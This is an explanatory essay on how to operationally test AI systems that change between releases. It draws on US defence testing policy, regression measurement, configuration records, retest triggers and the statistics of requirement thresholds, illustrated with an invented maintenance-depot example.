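# Operational testing of AI systems that change between releases

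## What operational testing asks, and why changing systems strain it

An operational test is a test of a whole system, with typical users doing realistic work in realistic conditions. Armed forces use such tests to find out whether a new aircraft, radar or radio will work for the people who have to rely on it. In the United States, the legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, covers both a field test of equipment "under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether it is effective and suitable for typical military users, and the evaluation of the results. Outside the military, a hospital that buys scheduling software, or a ministry that buys an AI model to summarise its correspondence, has the same reason to ask whether a product that performed well for its maker will perform well in daily use.

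Operational testing developed around equipment that changed slowly, but AI developers put out a new release every few months, sometimes every few weeks. A release is a version of a system that is used or proposed for use, either in place of an earlier version or beside it. By the time testers finish with one release, the next may already be in use.

Operational testing differs from developmental testing, which engineers and testers carry out during development to find faults and check the design. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), written by a committee of outside experts at the request of the US Department of Defense, explains the difference. Developmental testers start with single components and software and work up to the full system. They examine individual stresses and may exceed normal limits, since faults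 found early are cheaper to fix. Operational testers give a complete system, of the kind the factory will produce, to users with ordinary training who face an opposing force and its countermeasures. They seldom test extreme conditions, because they usually assume the design is basically mature and want to see how it performs in typical use.

Equipment tends to do worse in operational tests than its developmental record suggests. The National Research Council reports that the average time to a first failure is typically two to four times shorter in operational tests. Its committee suspected that incentives were partly to blame. Programmes that reveal problems early risk losing money, so contractors and officials favour test conditions in which the system can do well.

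### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

The questions an operational test must answer have standard names, which the Department of Defense currently defines in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Under this definition, the test covers the whole unit, including its people. A radar with excellent range could still leave its unit ineffective by flooding the operators with false alarms.

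Suitability concerns whether the unit can put the system into service and keep it there. The Pentagon's considerations include reliability, maintenance, training, documentation, safety, transport, the number of people needed, and how well the system works with other equipment. These matter because a system that breaks down every second day, or that only its designers can operate, is of little use however well it performs at its best.

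Survivability is how well the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. Testers look at how easily an enemy can find and engage the system, how much damage a hit does, and how quickly the users can recover. Attacks include gunfire, cyberattacks, and electronic interference. For weapons, testers also assess lethality.

Nearly the same questions apply to an office tool. Does the work get done better with it? Can the staff run it without its developers present? Does it keep working when somebody tries to break or trick it?

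### One large test before full production

Operational testing traditionally comes near the end of a system's development. The National Research Council describes a sequence of phases, each ending with a decision point called a milestone. Officials first refine a concept and approve a new programme at Milestone A. They then develop the technology until they have agreed on a well-defined design at Milestone B. Engineers build and check that design, and officials authorise a limited production run at Milestone C. Units from that run go into the operational test, and a system that passes generally goes into full-rate production and to the troops.

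This was meant to support a pass-or-fail decision at the moment when it mattered most, just before the government committed itself to buying in quantity. The logic is sound as long as the design has stopped changing. What testers learn about a handful of early units then holds for the hundreds or thousands that follow, and one expensive test can serve for the whole production run. A remnant of this logic is still in force. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon's test director has sent a report on the operational test to the Secretary of Defense and to the defence committees of Congress. (The rule makes officials wait for the report. It does not require the report to be favourable.)

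In practice, the process was looser than the diagram suggests. The National Research Council observed that the Pentagon had rarely terminated a critical system on test results alone, and quoted a finding from 2000 that 80% of recent Army systems brought to operational test had failed to reach even half of their reliability requirement. Requirements also changed during programmes. A review of 70 large programmes found 20 to 30 performance characteristics in each, between half and all of which had changed. The idea of testing a fixed weapon against a fixed standard was therefore always somewhat idealised. But officials revised those programmes' formal baselines only about once every two and a half years, which left enough time for a large test between revisions.

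### Fielding in stages

In 2001 the Pentagon adopted a policy that deliberately changed the order. Pagliano and O'Rourke (2006) explained it to members of Congress in *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs*. Under the older method, called "single step to full capability", the Pentagon defined a requirement and then worked towards a design that would meet all of it on first deployment, which usually took more than ten years for a complex weapon. Under evolutionary acquisition, developers quickly build a version that meets part of the requirement, perhaps 50% or 60%. Troops use it, and their experience shapes later versions until one meets the full requirement. The policy aimed to get useful equipment to the field sooner, learn from users, and avoid making a whole programme depend on immature technology.

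A single pass mark cannot work for a system developed in stages. The first version falls short of the full requirement by design, so a tester who applies that requirement will fail it and learn only what the programme's managers had already announced. One could write a separate, lower requirement for each stage. The National Research Council notes that programmes may do so in advance or wait until the stage begins. Waiting is sensible when nobody yet knows which technologies will work, but it also lets a programme set its own standard once it has a good idea of what it can achieve. Pagliano and O'Rourke raised a related worry that Congress might find years later that it had no well-defined initial benchmarks against which to measure a programme. Supporters of the policy replied that the old long-range projections had given only an illusion of knowledge, and that plans for the next few years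 would be more reliable. I think both sides have a point, but only the worry about benchmarks bears on testing.

The other difficulty is repeating the tests. A full operational test takes troops, test ranges and months of preparation, and a National Research Council committee concluded that it was unrealistic to hold one at every stage. The committee proposed keeping full tests for major upgrades and important new capabilities. In between, officials would rely on tests of the changed components, more realistic developmental tests, and the judgement of engineers and users. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to use testing to learn continuously about a system's strengths and weaknesses.

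The definition of the policy already contained a different standard. According to the National Research Council, each stage should produce a workable system that the forces could field if it proved superior to what they had. Under this standard, the baseline changes as the programme advances, because testers compare the first stage with the old equipment and each later stage with the one before it.

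Two decades later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many weapon programmes still follow a slow, linear path. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to streamline its test requirements and reduce oversight of testing. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise the testing policies by the end of the year.

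### What AI adds

Testers can treat an AI program as ordinary software if people wrote its rules by hand, as in an older expert system or a conventional spelling checker. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) attributes the added difficulty of testing AI to machine learning, in which developers train a model on many examples instead of writing its procedure themselves. Training produces numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, and most have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect.

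Testers of physical equipment often infer how it will behave between the conditions they test, but this is less reliable for learned models. If an aircraft flies well at two altitudes, it will probably fly well between them, and testers can use physics to predict where its behaviour will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. A learned model can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs. Its failures may be scattered among its successes rather than concentrated at the edge of a known range, and testers usually have no theory to predict where they are. A model with a good average score can therefore still perform very badly on some inputs.

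One model may also serve many uses. A traditional operational test starts from a description of typical missions and tries a few dozen scenarios at most. A language model can summarise a novel, compare two cuisines and write a computer program, and its users will think of more tasks after the test ends. Some of its abilities may surprise even its developers. The Department of Defense gives the example of ChatGPT's unexpected skill at writing programs from general descriptions. Nobody can write a requirement for an unforeseen ability, so testers have to find out which jobs a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the job they were asked to test.

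A model that its developer replaces within months may not leave enough time to plan a test, as a 12-year weapon programme does. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testing to keep pace with model development, though it excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Frequent updates also make it harder to reduce the testing needed by checking only what has changed, as the National Research Council had in mind for weapons. That approach works when engineers can point to a new engine or sensor, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour in places where nobody meant to change anything.

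These difficulties are greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers sometimes use staged release, giving access to a small group and then to successively wider ones, with a decision before each expansion. This resembles evolutionary acquisition, except that the audience grows while the model may stay the same. Misuse is also a more prominent concern than when an army buys a radio. The ability to find software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them, so a higher score can be a reason to hold a model back.

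### Two ways to judge a release

One way to judge a release is against a fixed requirement. Before the test, the buyer writes down a requirement threshold, the lowest performance it will accept, and the release passes if it reaches that level. Anyone who wants to lower the threshold after seeing the results has to do so openly. If the threshold reflects a real need, a pass is meaningful regardless of what the organisation used before. But requirements sometimes rest on weak evidence or describe technical characteristics that have little to do with success on the job. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure.

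The other way is to compare the release with a baseline, which may be the previous release, a rival system, or people working without the system. The aim is to find out whether users would be better off, and by how much. Testers may rely partly on a utility judgement, in which someone, usually a user or expert, assesses how much a system helps with the real job. Military testers have long run old equipment alongside new for this purpose, and the comparison is especially valuable when they have doubts about the requirement. But a release can improve on a poor baseline and still be poor, and an organisation that accepts one small gain after another can go for years without asking whether the system is good enough to use at all.

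An invented example shows how the two can conflict. A maintenance depot uses an AI tool to sort mechanics' written reports by type of fault. The tool must sort 90% of them correctly. The depot currently uses release 3, and the developer offers release 4. Testers give both releases the same 200 reports. Release 3 sorts 140 correctly, or 70%, and release 4 sorts 152 correctly, or 76%.

Release 4 would have needed to sort 180 reports correctly to meet the requirement. It fell 28 short, so a tester who applies the requirement must fail it. But it sorted 12 more reports correctly than release 3, which the depot uses now, so rejecting it would leave the mechanics with a worse tool. Accepting it would mean using a tool that doesn't meet the depot's own standard. Should the depot install release 4, keep release 3 until a later release reaches 90%, or stop using the tool?

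## Deciding what to test again in a new release

The depot's testers could give release 4 the same 200 reports as release 3 because a computer works through them in minutes. Other parts of an operational test take days or weeks, because testers have to watch people work to find out whether mechanics accept the tool's mistakes too readily or whether the tool slows them down on a busy shift. Testers can't do that for every release, so somebody must decide each time which earlier results still hold.

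Testers can decide what to test again in four steps. They record exactly what they are testing, list how it differs from what they tested last time, judge which uses each difference could affect, and choose a test accordingly.

### Recording the configuration

The organisation that runs a model usually gives it standing instructions, which users don't see, and may connect it to tools such as a search engine or a parts database. Safeguards block some requests and answers. The interface controls how much of an answer the user sees. These parts and the model version together form the configuration, and a test result applies to the configuration as a whole. If the depot's developer kept release 4's model but rewrote its instructions, the 76% might no longer describe the tool the mechanics have.

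A good record would let someone outside the project rebuild the set-up a year later. It includes the supplier's exact version identifier, since one product name may cover several versions, the full text of the instructions, the tools and their versions, the filter settings, any limit on how long the model may work on an answer, and screenshots of the interface. The developer then changes nothing until the test ends. If a security flaw forces a change midway, the testers note the time and separate the results from before and after the change.

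The National Research Council found in 2006 that none of the archives at the armed services' test agencies held everything a reader would need to understand the tested system, its operating conditions and its performance. When such details are missing, a later tester who gets a different result can't tell whether the new release or a change in the test set-up caused it.

Since September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI used as a programming aid, but a fielded AI system needs the same kind of record.

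The buyer depends on the supplier for many entries. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract guidance under which Pentagon buyers may ask suppliers about a model's training, evaluations, safeguards and other controls on its output. The Department of Defense goes further in DoDM 5000.101, its manual on operational testing of AI, by telling testers to help write contracts that give them access to the developer's configuration records, training data and models.

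### From a list of changes to a choice of test

Testers should list the changes by comparing the two records. A supplier's release notes are a useful start, but they describe what the developer meant to change. For each change on the list, engineers can trace which functions depend on the changed part, and users can point out which of those functions matter in their work.

Automated checks are the cheapest way to test a new release. A computer runs stored tasks through the old and new releases and scores the answers. In a limited test, a few typical users do the part of the job that a change may have affected. A full operational test covers the whole job, with a range of users and conditions, including attempts to break or trick the system.

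Suppose the depot's testers find four changes in release 4:

| Change | What it could affect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A new program connects the tool to the parts database | Reports that mention part numbers | Automated checks on those reports |
| The screen shows one suggested fault instead of three | Whether mechanics notice a wrong suggestion | Limited test with several mechanics |
| The developer has retrained the model | Possibly everything | Automated checks on all types of report, then a limited test where results have shifted |
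| The tool can order parts without asking | Spending, stock and safety | Full operational test |

The consequences of a mistake matter as well as its likelihood. The depot should test the ordering function thoroughly, even if adding it changed only a few lines of code, because a wrong part could ground an aircraft, while a misfiled report may waste an hour. The depot could also install release 4 with ordering switched off and postpone the full test.

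### The National Research Council's rule

For the last step, the National Research Council's rule was to reserve full operational tests for major upgrades and major new capabilities or subsystems. One reason was cost. The committee also doubted that testers could be reasonably confident of finding all the important faults in a very complex system. Some weapons already depended on tens of millions of lines of code, and a few dozen scenarios could exercise only a small fraction of the possible combinations of parts and conditions. The committee expected that a single all-encompassing test would soon be infeasible.

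The committee's example was the Peacekeeper, a nuclear missile that the United States tested in the early 1980s. Only 20 test flights were feasible, too few to cover the trajectories the missile might have to fly. Evaluators therefore relied mainly on a mathematical model of the missile, built from design data and earlier tests. They fitted the test missiles with extra instruments so that they could check the model in as many ways as possible on each flight. The committee concluded that even very limited testing could support a confident judgement.

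For the stages without a full test, the committee suggested bringing together people who know the system and statisticians who design experiments. They would identify the components and connections most likely to fail and run cheap tests on those. Testers can use statistical methods to choose a small set of cases in which every pair of components appears together at least once. They would also concentrate on user-reported faults, problems left over from earlier tests, and the latest modifications. The committee wanted programmes to treat even the repair of a fault as a new stage and to choose the type of test based on the nature of the repair.

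This assumes that engineers who know what changed can predict roughly where the effects will appear. The assumption holds fairly well for a missile, because its parts have known functions and obey known physics.

### Why the change list is a weaker guide for AI

A learned model uses the same parameters for many different tasks, so retraining it to improve its French may alter its arithmetic. The Department of Defense warns testers that even the same training inputs may produce different models on different training runs.

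Testers usually look for such side effects by counting regressions, the tasks that the old release did correctly and the new one gets wrong. Average scores can hide regressions. Release 4 sorted 12 more of the depot's reports correctly than release 3, which raised the average score from 70% to 76%. It may have fixed 12 errors and introduced none, or fixed all 60 of release 3's errors and introduced 48 new ones. In the second case, it would fail on about a third of the 140 reports that release 3 sorted correctly, and the mechanics would have a much harder time because they would no longer know when to trust the tool.

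Researchers have recently measured regressions after ordinary updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. It counted a regression whenever the older model had matched a human assessor's label exactly and the newer one did not. After a switch from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. The models were the same in both comparisons, so a tester who recorded only the model versions could not have explained the difference.

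Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and some of these regressions may be reasonable disagreements about borderline documents. Mathematics problems avoid that difficulty. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) used sets of them, with the models configured to give reproducible answers, so that chance variation between runs could not pass for a regression. Its measure is the negative flip rate, the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right:

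NFR = P(new wrong | old right)

In the depot's worst case this would be 48/140, or 34%. The study looked for signals, available while a model is running, that would predict which answers an update would spoil. With such a signal, testers could recheck only the doubtful tasks. None worked universally, though a signal may still be useful for a particular model and task.

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found that performance on several tasks had changed substantially. The newer studies show the same problem in much later models.

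In the relevance study, minor updates within one generation of models could be more stable than larger jumps, although even minor updates were volatile with the second set of instructions. Testers therefore have some reason to worry more about a new generation than about a small revision, but much less reason to skip whole categories of task because the developer didn't intend the update to affect them.

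The committee's rule also works poorly for large changes. A new model generation is a major new subsystem on any ordinary reading, so it would call for a full operational test. Developers release new generations so often that a buyer following the rule would be running full tests almost continuously, which the committee wanted to avoid.

A better rule for AI would be to run automated checks of all the important uses on every release, whatever the change list contains. Large shifts in the results would trigger a limited or full test, and so would any change in the system's job, its users or what it may do without permission. The change list would still help testers decide where to add tasks and where to put human observers.

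Automated checks suit this purpose because they can cover many tasks. If an update breaks one task in a hundred, a test of 30 randomly chosen tasks has about a 74% chance of missing the fault (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). With 300 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%. But a stored set of tasks loses value if the developer sees it, because the next release may be trained or tuned to do well on those tasks. The Department of Defense requires an independent test set that developers never receive, that shares no items with the training data, and that grows over time.

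These automated checks measure the model's answers but not how people react to them. A release that makes fewer errors but presents them more persuasively could lead mechanics to accept more wrong answers. Buyers who rely on automated checks for most releases should therefore still watch real users occasionally, even when every score is steady.

### Triggers after a system enters service

DoDM 5000.101 contains much of what such a procedure needs. Under this Department of Defense manual, a programme's manager must set the criteria that will trigger new operational tests and record them in the plan for supporting the system in service. The overall test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the system or its environment that may call for more testing. The manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and new enemy tactics among the reasons for measuring performance again. New enemy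 tactics could make even an unchanged model perform worse, because an enemy may learn to disguise the vehicles the model was trained to recognise.

Test plans must explain when, how and how often developers retrain the model, and which regression checks will follow. Testers must automate those checks as far as possible and help detect drift, a gradual change in the data that the system receives. They must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if it goes wrong.

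Going back to an earlier version takes preparation. Someone has to keep the old model, its instructions and compatible versions of its tools. The old release may also be unable to read data that users created with the new one. A depot that planned to fall back on release 3 would benefit from rehearsing the switch before installing release 4.

The manual leaves the actual triggers to each programme. It sets no amount of retraining, or drop in accuracy, that would automatically require a new test. This is reasonable for rules that cover everything from maintenance software to missile defence, but it leaves a lot to managers who are also trying to meet a schedule. There are signs that some programmes have not thought far ahead. In an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, three of ten officials on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor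 their systems after deployment, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported. (Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 in all.)

The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. The department promised to update the manual once methods for testing the excluded types had matured, but apparently had not done so by mid-2026. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes Pentagon rules, listed no revision of the manual among those it issued from January to early May. AFACPO's *Reference Documents*, a list of Air Force acquisition documents with entries up to July, still gave the December 2024 edition.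 Testers of a military chatbot can use the manual's methods, but it does not require them to.

### Which programmes must plan repeated tests

The Pentagon's general testing policies add little pressure to retest. Its weapon programmes follow one of several acquisition pathways, each with its own rules. In December 2025, GAO compared the testing policies for four of these pathways with the practices of leading companies. Only programmes on the software pathway had to plan iterative testing, which means testing a product repeatedly as its design changes. Programmes on the pathways for major weapons and for rapid prototyping and fielding did not, although they account for most spending on weapon systems. However, every programme must test cybersecurity iteratively throughout the system's life.

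GAO also read the plans of eight programmes and found no evidence that they were using the companies' practices. Pentagon officials had drafted a policy that would move all programmes towards continuous testing, but it was not yet in force.

This matters for AI because many military models are parts of larger systems. Software that picks out targets for a new helicopter may follow the helicopter's pathway. DoDM 5000.101 applies on every pathway and requires testing to keep up with changes to the model, but the general policy lets the helicopter's managers write a test plan without repeated tests. A manager could easily plan one large test for the aircraft and treat the model like any other part.

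### What counts as a new model

Lawmakers and AI developers must also decide which updates need a new safety assessment or a public report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

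The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead treat everything the original developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue through each update. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

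The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to update a model's safety report when they have grounds to think the report's reasoning no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed the model's abilities. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Developers have used similar criteria. Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, significant changes in how people could use an existing model, and minor updates that unexpectedly raised its abilities. The company can only identify those updates if it tests minor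 updates at least briefly.

These definitions are designed to catch increases in dangerous ability, but a buyer needs to know about much smaller changes. For example, a stricter filter that blocks discussion of explosives would not make a model new under any of these definitions, but it could make the model useless to a bomb disposal unit.

### Changes that the supplier does not announce

Many organisations use a model that runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without notice, and the buyer may learn of it only when users complain. Some suppliers let customers choose a fixed, dated version, which helps until the supplier retires it. A contract can require advance notice, a period in which the old and new versions run side by side, and a list of changes to any item in the configuration record.

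Buyers can also watch for changes themselves by running a stored set of tasks every day or week. They should first run it several times on a configuration they know to be stable to measure normal variation, because models often give slightly different answers to the same question. If later results fall well outside that variation, buyers have reason to ask the supplier what happened, and perhaps to test again. These runs will miss changes in tasks that the set doesn't cover.

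The US government has tried to rule out such surprises in military and intelligence systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this through contract clauses or other means. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing arrangements.

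The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a broader rule, under which nobody may modify such a system without prior approval. Under the memorandum itself, a supplier could make an immaterial change without asking, and the memorandum does not define "materially". The size of an update is a poor predictor of its effects, so a supplier may honestly consider a change trivial and still break something. It is safest for a tester to treat any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards as material until checks on the real job indicate otherwise.

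Agencies can comply most directly by running a fixed copy of the model on their own computers, where the supplier cannot change it. They would then have to install security fixes and better releases themselves and decide what testing each one needs. The same memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models available without delay, and the Pentagon separately aims to deploy new models within 30 days. Under that pressure, an approval step will add little protection unless testers have stored tasks, records of the current configuration and retest criteria ready before the supplier asks for approval.

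## Testing a release against a fixed requirement

After a new release is tested, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. Release 4 of the depot's tool sorted 76% of reports correctly, well below the requirement threshold of 90%, so that decision looks easy. It is harder when a result is close to the threshold, because a test covers only a sample of the work, and a release may do better or worse on that sample than on the work as a whole.

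### Writing the requirement

"The tool must be 90% accurate" is too vague to test. The depot first needs a measure, such as the share of reports that the tool files under the fault type a senior mechanic would choose. The 90% is then the minimum score on that measure. The depot also has to fix the test conditions: reports from ordinary shifts, with the usual abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and the tool set up as the mechanics will have it. Finally, it has to decide how confident it wants to be in the result. Filing 9 of 10 reports correctly and filing 900 of 1,000 correctly are both 90%, but the larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of the tool's accuracy.

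Pentagon requirements usually pair the threshold with an objective. The Department of Defense defines an objective as the goal beyond which further gains are not worth the extra money. *Requirements Rationale*, guidance from the office of the Pentagon's test director (DOT&E), gives the example of an attack aircraft that must hold a data link with a drone at 50 km (the threshold) and would ideally hold it at 100 km (the objective). Managers may trade performance against cost between the two values. A system that reaches the threshold but misses the objective still passes.

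Planners should settle all this before the test. Under the template in the Defense Acquisition Guidebook's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan*, they list both values for every key requirement and match each requirement to the test that will measure it.

### Two errors and the price of avoiding them

A test can lead the buyer to accept a bad system, which harms the users, or to reject a good one, which harms the developer and makes the users wait longer than necessary. For a given number of trials, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

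Suppose a buyer wants to show that a system succeeds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, and will allow no failures in the test. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test results may overturn. Here it is that the system is no better than 90%. A system at exactly 90% gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.9^n, so the buyer needs the smallest n that brings this down to 5% or less:

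0.9^28 ≈ 0.052

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

The test therefore takes 29 trials. The 95% means that a system at or below 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of passing systems are good, because that share also depends on how many bad systems the developers submit.

The test protects users well, but it is brutal to developers. A system with a true success rate of 95%, comfortably above the requirement, passes only about 23% of the time (0.95^29 ≈ 0.23). The buyer can be fairer by allowing some failures in a longer test:

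| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show 90% with 95% confidence | Chance that a 95% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

Stricter requirements take many more trials to test. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no failures, and a system that truly succeeds 99.5% of the time would pass that test only 22% of the time. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so a 99.9% requirement takes about 3,000.

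Automated checks can run 299 or even 3,000 trials, but nobody can watch mechanics work that many shifts with the tool, so a buyer who wants 99% reliability from people and tool together will have to accept weaker evidence. The trials must also be independent. Giving a model the same report 299 times shows how consistently it answers that report, but almost nothing about how it handles others.

Frequent releases give a developer many chances to pass by luck, a problem that weapon testers seldom had. If a developer submits ten releases in a row, each with a true rate of exactly 90%, and a buyer gives each one the 29-trial test with fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. A buyer who looks only at the pass will think the developer has improved the tool. Repeating the test on fresh tasks before accepting a release would catch most of these lucky passes.

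### Who has to prove what

The 29-trial test puts the burden of proof on the system. A buyer could instead presume that the system is good enough and reject it only if the results show otherwise, or could take the score at face value. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a collection of training material, compares these approaches. For the depot's 200 reports and its 90% requirement, they work out as follows:

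| Rule | Correct reports needed to pass | Chance that an 85% tool passes | Chance that a 95% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only with 95% confidence that the tool meets 90% | 188 | under 0.1% | 80% |
| Take the score at face value | 180 | 3% | over 99% |
| Reject only with 95% confidence that the tool falls short | 173 | 32% | over 99% |

A release that sorted 185 reports correctly would pass or fail depending on the rule used, even if everyone agreed on the 90% requirement. Release 4 sorted 152 correctly and fails under every rule. The usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 70% to 82%, well below the requirement. If its true rate were 90%, the chance of a score this low would be less than one in ten million.

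The burden of proof also affects how much testing people are willing to pay for. DOT&E points out that when a system must be shown to be good, its manager has a reason to fund a large test, which gives a good system a better chance of passing. If testers must instead show that the system is bad, a small test is better for the manager. If the depot used only five reports and required strong evidence to reject the tool, it would reject it only after at least three errors. Release 3 would then pass 84% of the time, assuming its true rate is the 70% it scored.

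DOT&E proposed requiring proof that a system meets its requirement where falling short is unacceptable, as with parachutes and body armour, and accepting the test score as it stands for most other new systems. The depot could reasonably likewise set a strict test for any function that orders parts and a looser one for sorting reports, because a mechanic will read the reports anyway.

Even an indulgent test needs a fair number of trials if it is to catch anything. DOT&E's example is a missile that must hit its target 80% of the time. Testers presume that it does, accept a 20% risk of wrongly failing it, and want an 80% chance of catching a missile that really hits only 70% of the time. They need 55 shots, and the missile fails if it scores 41 hits or fewer. One calculation method in the same tutorial produced an answer of five shots. It looked like a bargain until one read the other column,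 which gave a 67% risk of failing a missile that met the requirement. (With five shots, a single miss was enough to fail it.)

### Why fix the number beforehand

The best argument for a threshold is that people choose it before they know who will benefit. After a disappointing test, almost any organisation can find reasons to call a result of 76% good, but if it has already put a 90% requirement in writing, it can't quietly lower the standard.

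The Pentagon has built procedures around this idea. A senior military committee must approve changes to the threshold for a key requirement, according to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*. Under the rules collected in the Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, the test director must approve the plan in writing before an operational test of a major programme begins, and generally must agree to later changes. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. A depot could write similar rules on one page.

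A threshold is also easy to enforce in principle, because a buyer can write it into a contract and withhold payment if the system falls short. But the National Research Council quoted the Pentagon test director's finding that more systems failed to meet their reliability requirements after officials streamlined the buying process.

A fixed threshold also doesn't change when competing products do. If every tool on the market sorts between 70% and 78% of reports correctly, a buyer who needs 90% will see that none is good enough, while one who only compares the tools will pick the one at 78%. This also matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which AI developers have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model, because the ability is just as dangerous if a rival releases a similar model.

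These advantages depend on the number being a good one. Often it isn't.

### Numbers without a basis

DOT&E warns testers that requirements documents sometimes give no operational reason for a requirement or its threshold, and asks them to supply one in the test plan. One of its model answers covers a Marine Corps heavy-lift helicopter that must complete its mission with 89% reliability, with an objective of 90%. The answer describes a mission in which 28 aircraft must carry 73 loads from ship to shore over 110 nautical miles in one night. It does not explain how the 89% threshold follows from that mission, or why 85% would have been too low.

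The one-point gap between threshold and objective is even stranger, because testers would need about 2,700 missions to tell a true 89% from a true 90% with a 20% risk of each type of error. No operational test will show whether the helicopter reached its objective, and I doubt that Marines would notice a one-point difference.

Another of DOT&E's examples includes the reason for its requirement. An attack helicopter must fly an average of 20 hours between failures that end a mission, because that is 20% better than the current fleet's average. The fixed requirement is therefore a comparison with a baseline, expressed as a number. If the current fleet improves while the new helicopter is in development, 20 hours will no longer be the 20% improvement the buyer wanted.

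Part of the trouble is that the Pentagon's definition of a threshold mixes what users need with what engineers expect to deliver. AcqNotes gives that definition as the minimum acceptable value "considered achievable" within the available money, time and technology. If the depot's 90% came from a developer's optimistic forecast, release 4's failure shows that the forecast was wrong, but it may not show whether mechanics can use the tool.

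### Meeting every requirement and missing the mission

The P-8A Poseidon is a US Navy patrol aircraft designed mainly to find and sink submarines. In January 2014 Admiral Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, flew in one and praised it for exceeding its key performance parameters, the Pentagon's term for the most important requirements, "by a wide margin" (*Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes*, 2014). The same month, the Pentagon's test director reported that the aircraft was not effective for searching wide areas for submarines (quoted in Australian Aviation).

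Both men could have been right, because the key requirements covered such things as reliability, radios, self-protection and how far the aircraft could carry its weapons and sonar buoys. None of them directly measured whether it could find a submarine. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014), the director wrote that the contractor could, in an extreme case, deliver an aircraft that met every key requirement but had no mission capability.

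As a result, by the time officials approved full-rate production, the programme manager had accepted 13 aircraft, costing $2.6 billion, that could not fully perform their primary missions, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Naval Air Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver Requests* (2015). The Inspector General traced the problem to guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which did not specifically require the people writing requirements to designate the characteristics most important to the mission as primary. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs agreed with the recommendation to change the guidance.

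A contractor can promise range and reliability because they are properties of the aircraft. Finding a submarine also depends on the crew, the water and the submarine's captain, so a contractor will resist being held to it. AI buyers face the same temptation to require only what the developer can control. The developer of the depot's tool can control its sorting accuracy, but the depot wants aircraft back in the air sooner, with fewer repeat repairs. A tool could reach 90% accuracy without changing repair times.

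### Averages that hide bad conditions

A single percentage also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a later release sorts 180 of 200 reports correctly and so meets the requirement. If 170 of the reports concern engines and 30 concern landing gear, the tool could have sorted 165 of the engine reports correctly but only 15, or half, of the landing-gear reports.

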